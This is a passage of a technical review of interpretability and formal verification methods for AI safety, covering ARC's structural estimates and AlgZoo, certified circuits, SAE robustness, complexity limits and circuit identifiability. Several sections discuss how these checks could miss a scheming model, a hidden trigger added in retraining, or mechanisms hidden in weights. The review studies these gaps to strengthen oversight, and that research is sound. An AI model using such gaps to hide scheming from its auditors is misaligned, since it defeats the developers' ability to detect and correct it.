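For a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used the kind of neuron just described. With 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes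 longer to run than sampling.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Ordinary sampling with the same computation would usually find no examples, and on average its estimate would be less accurate than guessing zero. This is the best evidence so far that structural estimates can measure the probability of failures that sampling would miss, but it covers only untrained networks.

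ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes other ARC estimates that compete with sampling on some purely mathematical problems, such as estimating how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a random set of logical conditions. Randomness helps in all these cases because the default assumption of no structure is nearly correct. In a trained network, training may have created some of the higher-order departures that the algorithm drops. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* likens its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the advice after every step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

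### AlgZoo

ARC had already shown how much harder trained networks are. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

One model in this family has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000. It decides by calculating a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs x₀ and x₁ fall into. In four regions, comparing the coefficients is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the model errs only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. These cases make up about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of all inputs, or one in 13,000, which is very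 close to the measured error rate. Estimating the rate this closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 from checking the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 from comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 11 from each of the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation behind the model, so it considers the model fully understood.

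The largest model that ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters and handles lists of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to estimate the model's accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would.

The next model ARC studied in depth has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, takes lists of ten numbers as input, and is 95.3 per cent accurate. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Several of them track the largest number seen so far with one item left out, which reveals the second largest number when the item left out is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the trained model's other neurons have denser connections, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC couldn't turn its partial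 understanding into an accuracy estimate that matched sampling. It left this as an open challenge, and said that success on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major breakthrough.

The researchers found meaningful features and used them to build a better network, which might have counted as a success in conventional interpretability, but ARC's stricter test shows there was much they still didn't know. According to the 2026 overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and using it in an estimate.

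### Objections to the agenda

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 has published a detailed critique of its plans. The main worry is that a search for explanations could miss scheming, in which a model behaves well for strategic reasons while pursuing other aims. The search has limited computation, which will go to whatever improves its score the most. Scheming that affects one output in a billion barely changes the model's average performance, so the search might run out of computation before finding it.

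Changing the score doesn't obviously help. Some facts have no explanation inside a network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because its training text usually continued that way, and the search has to accept this as given. But if it can accept regularities like this, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" and miss the scheming. If the score rewards deeper explanations instead, the search could waste effort on things the model never worked out. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and the search could use up its time working out that gravity explains both.

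ARC has since changed its plan, and in 2026 it replied that the search no longer needs to choose what to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would get advice of roughly the same size, covering all the structure the network had learned. The estimator would handle unstructured details through extra computation. The search could not accept facts about how the network computes, but it could still accept facts about the training data. ARC would prefer the simplest such facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. The good behaviour would therefore have to follow from an account of the model's workings, and that account would include any scheming.

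This answer is coherent, but it requires a complete explanation, which ARC couldn't find even for a network with 432 parameters. ARC accepts that the change moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. Its director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. One advantage of the new plan is that researchers could see it fail on small networks long before anyone relies on it for safety.

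Another objection is that nobody has a formula for the prompts people send to a chatbot, so any estimate about them has to involve sampling. The 2026 overview argues that this is acceptable, because training may have shaped the model to fool its testers, while nothing has shaped the data that way. Researchers could therefore learn about the inputs from samples and still analyse the model mechanistically. The distinction between data and model is less clear when a model browses the web, runs code or deals with other AI systems, and ARC has spent little time on the details.

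The estimate also needs a precise definition of a catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* suggests using another AI system as a detector, and acknowledges that a smarter model might fool it. The detector's mistakes would carry over into the estimate, just as an automated grader's mistakes would carry over into a proof that relies on it.

### Reusing an estimate after retraining

If the conjecture is right, an estimator would work for every training run of the same architecture, but it would need new advice for each run because the advice describes one particular set of weights. In a version that ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm follows the training process and builds the advice as the network learns. This takes about as much computation as the training itself, so it could roughly double the computation needed for each run. The conjectured accuracy is also an average over random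 seeds, so the estimate for any one run could still be poor.

Fine-tuning looks more favourable, because a developer could start from the original model's advice and update it after every training step. This would need an algorithm for updating the advice, which nobody has yet built for a realistic network.

Advice from an earlier training run could at least suggest what to look for in a new one. AlgZoo would make this easy to test, because it includes five more networks with the same architecture as the 432-parameter model, trained from different seeds. Researchers could check whether these also have neurons that track the largest number with one item left out. ARC says that a good method should work on these networks too, but it hadn't analysed them when it released the collection.

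Advice from an earlier training run can't replace a new search, because the retrained model may contain something the earlier one lacked. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism this way, even a careful study of the finished model would miss it, which is why ARC wants to watch the training. An outside auditor with only the final weights might be unable to do the check.

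Out-of-date advice is also riskier than an out-of-date proof strategy, which gives a low bound as a warning. ARC's estimator treats any structure missing from the advice as absent, and ARC doesn't require it to check whether the advice is accurate. If retraining added a hidden trigger, the estimator could report the same low failure rate as before. Comparing the estimate with sampled outputs would expose the mistake only if failures were common enough to appear in the sample.

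## Certified bounds on circuits and sparse autoencoders

A neural network verifier is a program that proves limits on a network's output. Unlike the compact proofs for small transformers, it doesn't need a person to explain how the network works. It can't miss a hidden trigger among the inputs it covers, whereas ARC's estimates could, but it usually covers only a small region around each input. In 2026, two groups of researchers used verifiers to check interpretability results, one for circuits in image classifiers and the other for sparse autoencoders in language models.

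### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

The user gives the verifier a network, a set of inputs and a description of which outputs count as unsafe. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. The set is usually continuous, such as every image whose pixels each differ from those of a particular photo by at most 1 per cent. Testing cannot cover all these images because there are infinitely many.

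Consider one neuron with two inputs:

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, output = max(0, z)

This is a ReLU neuron, which replaces negative values with 0. Suppose x₁ can be anything within 0.1 of 1, and x₂ anything within 0.1 of 0.5. Then z is lowest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.5. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5. The output therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If only outputs above 2 were unsafe, these bounds would prove the neuron safe for all these inputs.

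This method, interval arithmetic, is exact for one neuron, but over several steps it has the same weakness as adding separate worst cases in a compact proof. If a hidden number h lies between 1 and 2 and a sparse autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, the error h − h is 0, but subtracting the interval from itself gives a range from −1 to 1. To avoid this, a verifier can write h as 1.5 + 0.5β, where β lies between −1 and 1, and keep β in the calculation so that it cancels. Mathematicians call a set written this way a zonotope.

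The verifier also loses precision when a neuron might be either on or off. If x₁ and x₂ could each vary by 0.4, z would range from −1 to 3. The verifier then replaces the bend at 0 with a straight line and an allowance for error, which in this case gives

output = 0.75z + 0.375 ± 0.375.

Every uncertain neuron adds another allowance, so the calculated range tends to widen from layer to layer. The true output always lies inside the range, but if the range includes an unsafe output, the bound may just be too loose. For ReLU networks, a verifier can determine whether the network can produce that output by treating each uncertain neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, but 30 uncertain neurons can produce about a billion cases.

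### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

Researchers usually test a circuit by patching, which means replacing the activations of all components outside the circuit with constants, such as zeros or averages, and comparing the patched model with the full model on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a proof instead of a sample to make this comparison.

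They define two guarantees. A circuit is input-robust if, with the other components fixed at constants α,

‖circuit(z, α) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a continuous set.

The set consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen data points, and δ is the tolerance. A circuit is patching-robust if it still matches the model on a given input x when the replaced activations take any values that the model would produce on some input in a continuous set. This answers an old criticism of patching with zeros, that a component may never output zero in ordinary use and the test result may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice.

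These guarantees compare two networks, but a verifier normally analyses one, so Hadad and colleagues build a doubled network. To check input robustness, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and feed both the same input. The verifier then bounds the distance between their outputs. To check patching robustness, they feed separate inputs to the two halves, z to the full model and x to the copy, and the full model passes its activations to the copy's non-circuit components.

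The basic search starts with the whole model and tries to remove one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier can still certify what remains. Ideally this would produce a small circuit, but "minimal" can mean several things. To show the differences, the paper uses a toy network that combines six components with XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. Anything combined with itself therefore cancels. The components are

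v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0,

and the output of the whole network is x₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks the match | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
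| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The paper illustrates quasi-minimality with the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, but that circuit is also locally minimal. In the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, v₂ and v₃ contribute copies of x₁ that cancel, so both components are unnecessary. A search that removes one component at a time would miss this, because removing only one of them leaves a circuit that no longer matches the model. The circuits {v₂, v₄} and {v₁} share no components, yet both are subset-minimal and compute the same function, so even a certified minimal circuit may not be the only one.

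Hadad and colleagues prove that the simple search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match. The XOR network violates this condition because the circuit {v₁} matches the model but {v₁, v₂} doesn't. The condition holds if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching set includes the input set, and any mixture of reachable activations also counts as reachable.

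The search for the smallest possible circuit uses blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every matching circuit must include at least one. If the blocking sets were {A, B} and {B, C}, B alone might be enough. The size of the smallest selection that includes a member of every known blocking set is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs the simple search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have met the guarantee.

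They tested the method on small image classifiers, searching for 100 circuits per dataset. The components were neurons in the classifier for handwritten digits (MNIST) and filters in the others. The table compares circuits that matched the model on sampled inputs with circuits that the verifier certified for a whole neighbourhood.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, certified | Mean time for certified search |
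|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held, necessarily, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier can't certify. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that the certified ones needed only a few more components. Patching gave a similar result, with circuits chosen using zeros or averages staying faithful in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases when the replaced activations could vary. The certified searches took considerably longer than the sampled ones, which averaged less than half a second.

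Such a certificate doesn't explain what the circuit computes, and it doesn't apply outside the chosen neighbourhoods. As with a compact proof, a developer would have to rerun the verifier after fine-tuning, but could test the old circuit before searching for a new one. The old circuit can't be reused this way for a fresh training run, because the new model's components don't correspond to the old ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that certified circuits and compact proofs both remain limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale.

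### Sparse autoencoder features under paraphrase

Language models are harder to verify because they are larger and their inputs are words, which don't vary continuously. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with the hidden states instead of the words, studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but imitates the output of an MLP block rather than reproducing a hidden state.

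An auditor might block a request because the features for growing a pathogen are active. This works only if those features stay active when someone rewords the request. To test this, Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, chose an ambiguous word in each and changed the text before it. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, and a medium change replaced every content word before the chosen one. For a major change, a language model rephrased the sentence.

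They recorded the hidden states at the chosen word for all the variants and drew a box around them, using the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. They then searched the box for a point that changed the 20 strongest features as much as possible. They measured the change with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both top-20 lists by the number in at least one. If 10 of the 20 features survive, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers.

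| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
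| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.79 means that about 18 of the 20 features remain, and an index of 0.13 means that fewer than five do. The paper emphasizes falls of 73 per cent for minor changes and 95 per cent for major ones, but both figures come from the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE. With the GPT-2 transcoder, the index was still 0.70 after a minor change, even in the worst layer.

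These figures also describe the most damaging points the search could find, and most points in a box aren't the hidden states of any real sentence. The box lets all 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 hidden state vary independently. The paper's main example is the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", with "someone" changed to "somebody". On the original sentence, four of the eight strongest features at "culture" in Gemma 2 2B were related to biology. Ladner and Althoff set the search to suppress those four, and it found a point in the box where none of them remained among the top eight. They didn't show that typing "somebody" would have this effect.

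### Delta-equivalence

Stable features aren't enough by themselves. If an SAE always displayed the same harmless features, its Jaccard index would be a perfect 1, but the auditor would learn nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely the replacement network follows the original. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of hidden states H if

largest coordinate of |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H.

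For a transcoder, the comparison is between its output and the MLP's. A small δ means the replacement is faithful throughout the set, including at untested points.

The smallest valid δ usually can't be calculated exactly, so Ladner and Althoff bound it. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound, and the verifier gives an upper bound. For layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 after a minor change, and 0.19 and 1.9 after a major one. The gap widens because larger boxes leave more features undecided, meaning they could be on at some points in the box and off at others. After a major change, this applied to almost all of this SAE's 131,072 features.

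An SAE this wide would normally be too large for a verifier to handle, but it has only one nonlinear layer, with a matrix on each side. Once the verifier has bounded that layer, it can multiply the matrices together instead of tracking thousands of features separately. For GPT-2, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 32. The median time was 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

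In GPT-2, the certified error of the SAE at layer 1 was below 1, about as much as the paraphrases changed the hidden state. It grew much larger in later layers. The searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. The other models showed the same trend.

Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned a GPT-2 SAE at layer 6 to make it easier to verify. During training, they calculated the range of possible errors over each box and penalised wider ranges. This reduced the certified error by about 90 per cent compared with the original SAE, but the bound was still large. With the default settings, its median was 50.5 and it exceeded 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, although the typical box extended only 0.69 from its centre.

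The benefit also depends on the size of the set. Another test let every coordinate vary by the same fixed amount and compared the median certified errors.

| Allowed change in each coordinate | Original SAE | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,100 |

On the smallest set, the retrained SAE was nearly three times worse. Retraining improved the worst case over a wide region partly by giving up accuracy near the original hidden state. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Ladner and Althoff count this as a gain in interpretability, since a shorter list of active features is easier to read, but they warn that an SAE with too few features might never represent an unsafe one.

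The verifier can also prove that particular features stay in the top 20. It calculates the lowest and highest activation of every feature over the box, and a feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after the retraining, only 2 to 3 of the original 20 features passed this test.

The instability may come from the model rather than the SAE. The model's most likely next token changed on 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful SAE should show different features when the model computes something different. However, the 21 per cent was measured on real paraphrases, while the feature guarantee covers the whole box, so the figure doesn't establish how much of the instability comes from the model. If the model isn't stable, a better SAE can't by itself give an auditor stable features.

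Another serious limit is that these certificates don't cover the whole model. A full guarantee would start with the set of possible paraphrases at the input and follow it through every layer, but the calculated ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Ladner and Althoff therefore built a separate box at each layer from the hidden states of paraphrases they had run. The guarantee covers every hidden state in that box, but a paraphrase they didn't run might produce a hidden state outside it.

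They hope to link the layers by showing that every output of one block falls inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would greatly increase the certified error. In the test with a fixed change per coordinate, raising that change from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the retrained SAE's certified error from 95 to about 18,000, though those boxes had a different shape. The other options are to use more computation to get tighter bounds or to retrain the language model itself.

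δ-equivalence could also be used to test successor models, which Ladner and Althoff haven't tried. A developer could keep the old SAE, collect new hidden states after fine-tuning and measure how much the certified error had grown. Training a new SAE instead would make the features harder to compare, because SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features.

### Why no verifier can handle every model

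Better engineering could tighten these bounds, but complexity theory suggests that some of the difficulty is permanent. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. If someone finds an unsafe input, anyone can confirm it by running the network. But no known method can find such an input, or rule one out, in a practical amount of time on every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the result to networks with only four neurons per layer, so making layers narrower doesn't remove the problem.

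Verification is hard because neurons are nonlinear. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the previously studied verification problems become tractable if every neuron simply passes on its input. The difficulty also depends on the logical form of the property. A single prompt can refute "no prompt makes the model comply", but refuting "no trigger makes the model comply with every harmful request" requires finding a trigger and checking it against every request. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" generally puts the problem in a class that theorists believe is harder.

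The known results for transformers are even less favourable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses an idealised type in which each attention step picks out exactly one token. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same strings. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case running time of any algorithm for either problem therefore grows doubly exponentially. A safety researcher might ask similar questions, such as whether any prompt gets past a model's refusals or whether fine-tuning has changed which prompts it refuses.

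The reason is that a small transformer of this type can count up to about 2^(2^N), where N sets its size. For N = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for N = 6 it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The shortest string it accepts can be similarly long. Real language models have a maximum input length, which excludes such strings, but there are still far too many shorter ones to check one by one.

For general programs, no algorithm can verify safety in every case, however long it runs. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies to AI in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. If a checker could determine whether any program ever does something unsafe, it could also determine whether any harmless program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P and then does something unsafe, and check whether the new program is safe,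 which it is only if P never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes.

The theorem concerns what a program does. Facts about the program's structure, such as its number of states, remain easy to check. The theorem also doesn't apply to a single pass through a transformer, because the pass always finishes. It becomes relevant when a model is part of a system that can run arbitrary code with unlimited memory.

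Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can predict, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next modification. This rules out a universal method for certifying all future versions in advance, but a developer could still check each new version after the change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified in principle, although the computation may be intractable.

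Yao (2025) draws much broader conclusions in *The Alignment Trap*, claiming that verifying safety is intractable even if the model may make some errors, and that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The intractability result assumes models flexible enough to fit any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and it requires a worst-case guarantee. A particular trained model may have structure that makes it much easier to check than the hardest model its architecture allows.

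Großmann, who doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, agrees that worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. In the circuit search by Hadad and colleagues, for example, choosing the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often handle it efficiently.

### Models designed to be easier to verify

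If difficulty depends on the model, developers could train models that are easier to check. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to follow.

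They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. At the same general performance, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

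In another model, the researchers used their understanding of a circuit to predict failures that their task examples hadn't revealed. This model determines whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average. The full model made the mistake they expected, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

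Gao and colleagues replaced values in the rest of the model with averages and found that their circuits still performed the tasks. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance. This is strong experimental evidence but not a proof, and Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen by replacing values with averages often fail under other replacement values. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports, also from experiments, that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood one by one, unlike those of ordinary models.

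Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach frontier capability. They suggest instead training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one in a narrow area such as refusal or deception. They tested this on closing quotation marks in strings, using trained mappings between the two models' hidden states. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker in a second task.

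*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a proof for a similarly simple circuit. In a model the size of GPT-2, the circuit for quotation marks runs through one MLP and one attention head. It has no normalisation steps, and a fixed program replaces the learned calculation that decides where the head attends. This removes operations that could leave a verifier without a definite answer. The verifier used exact arithmetic to certify the circuit's choice on all 1,280 prompts in the stated set in 67 seconds. It also proved that the choice is robust within a small margin around each prompt.

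The guarantee covers only those prompts and the specially adapted model. With so few prompts, anyone could run the model on all of them, so the guarantee mainly adds the margin around each one. The circuit resembles the one Gao and colleagues found, with an early MLP that identifies the quotation mark and a later head that copies its type. The paper claims only that the two mechanisms are similar in outline.

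In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a small network directly from a specification instead of training it, and a certificate identifies the inputs on which the network matches the specification exactly. The network would still be certified if the specification contained an outdated tax schedule. On inputs outside the certified set, it can give wrong answers without warning.

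## Whether an explanation of a model is unique

A developer who has found a refusal circuit in one model can look for it again after fine-tuning, but the result is informative only if the original evidence fitted that circuit and no other. Suppose the old model had two circuits, either of which could account for its refusals, and the developer found only one. If fine-tuning destroys that circuit, the model may still refuse using the other, and the check raises a false alarm. It would be worse if the known circuit survived but the model no longer relied on it, because the check would then pass even if refusal had deteriorated.

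*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set. Two explanations conflict if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Identifiability is a separate problem from the choice of basis, which changes the numbers in a hidden state but not what the network computes.

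### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough that they could try every possible circuit. They tested the two strategies that researchers normally use. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its steps.

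In the circuit-first strategy, interpreting a circuit meant assigning a logic gate to each neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0.3 as "true", and AND if we count only outputs above 0.7. Both descriptions are accurate. Neurons in later layers rule out some of these readings, but often several remain.

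The algorithm-first strategy has a similar problem, because there are many ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such algorithms that a network of this depth could contain, and tested two of them by hand.

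| Strategy | What might not be unique | Result in one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Which circuit reproduces the behaviour | 85 circuits did so perfectly |
| Circuit first | What a given circuit computes | 536 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Algorithm first | Which algorithm the network follows | Both of the algorithms tested fitted perfectly |
| Algorithm first | Where the algorithm is located | 159 perfect locations for the two algorithms |

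One network with six hidden neurons has more than 45,000 explanations, and most of them conflict. Preferring the simplest doesn't settle which one to accept, because several may be equally simple, and a single extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width from two to five neurons per layer, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the densest circuits. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks.

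They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each. Those layers contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so few observations can rule out a wrong explanation. A language model can receive far more inputs, and each one could rule out some candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but say that someone would have to show why.

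*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) identified the group of neurons that seemed responsible for an answer in pre-trained language models from three families, then tested every subset of that group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If refusal follows the same pattern, a circuit found on borderline requests would be the least likely to be unique. The paper also found that two standard interventions, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

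Researchers also have to choose how finely to describe a circuit. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks share most of their parts across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks also involve largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits built from individual neurons are specific to a task, but the neurons vary from one example to the next. A developer who looked for "the refusal circuit" after retraining could therefore find a coarse one in almost any model, but rarely a fine-grained one.

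### Causal abstraction

A circuit can reproduce a network's outputs without following the same steps. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than matching outputs. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's hidden states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on a hidden state has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding variable.

One algorithm for XOR computes u (at least one input is true) and v (both inputs are true), then answers "u and not v". If only the first input is true, u is true and v is false, so the answer is true. If both inputs are true, v is true, and copying that value into the first calculation changes its answer to false. A researcher who thinks that certain neurons hold v can copy their activations from the network's run with both inputs true into its run with only the first true, and check whether the network's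 answer also becomes false. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. All 159 locations in the XOR network scored 100 per cent, so even this stricter test didn't distinguish between them.

In larger networks, a variable may not have its own set of neurons, so researchers use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to rewrite the hidden state in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two forward passes and then convert the result back into a hidden state. The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each variable along particular directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption and allows any invertible map, however complicated.

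Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the standard empty. If any alignment map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect match for any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
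- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers on the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each hidden state identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input from the hidden state and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, the map can produce a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the match provides no information about how the network computes its answers.

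The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights if one ignores rounding, though the third can fail in theory. A more important limit is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

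The paper tested this in practice by training maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John with the right name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a complicated nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which can't be following it because they can't do the task. Nonlinear maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task even after full training.

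The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. A nonlinear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every checkpoint, including the first. A linear map's score rose along with the model's accuracy, as it should if the map were detecting something the model had learned.

This is a good practical reason to restrict the maps to linear ones, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn it into a formal argument. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss.

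*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can be misleading. On some tasks, rotations failed to find meaningful variables, while a more general linear map could succeed. But the more general map could also link unrelated features into a "parasite" that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one experiment, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

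Testing a map on new inputs offers some protection against false matches. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training, accuracy was low. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network is another useful control, because any match there must come from the map. A claim that a model follows some algorithm should therefore specify which maps the researchers allowed and how well those maps did on both tests.

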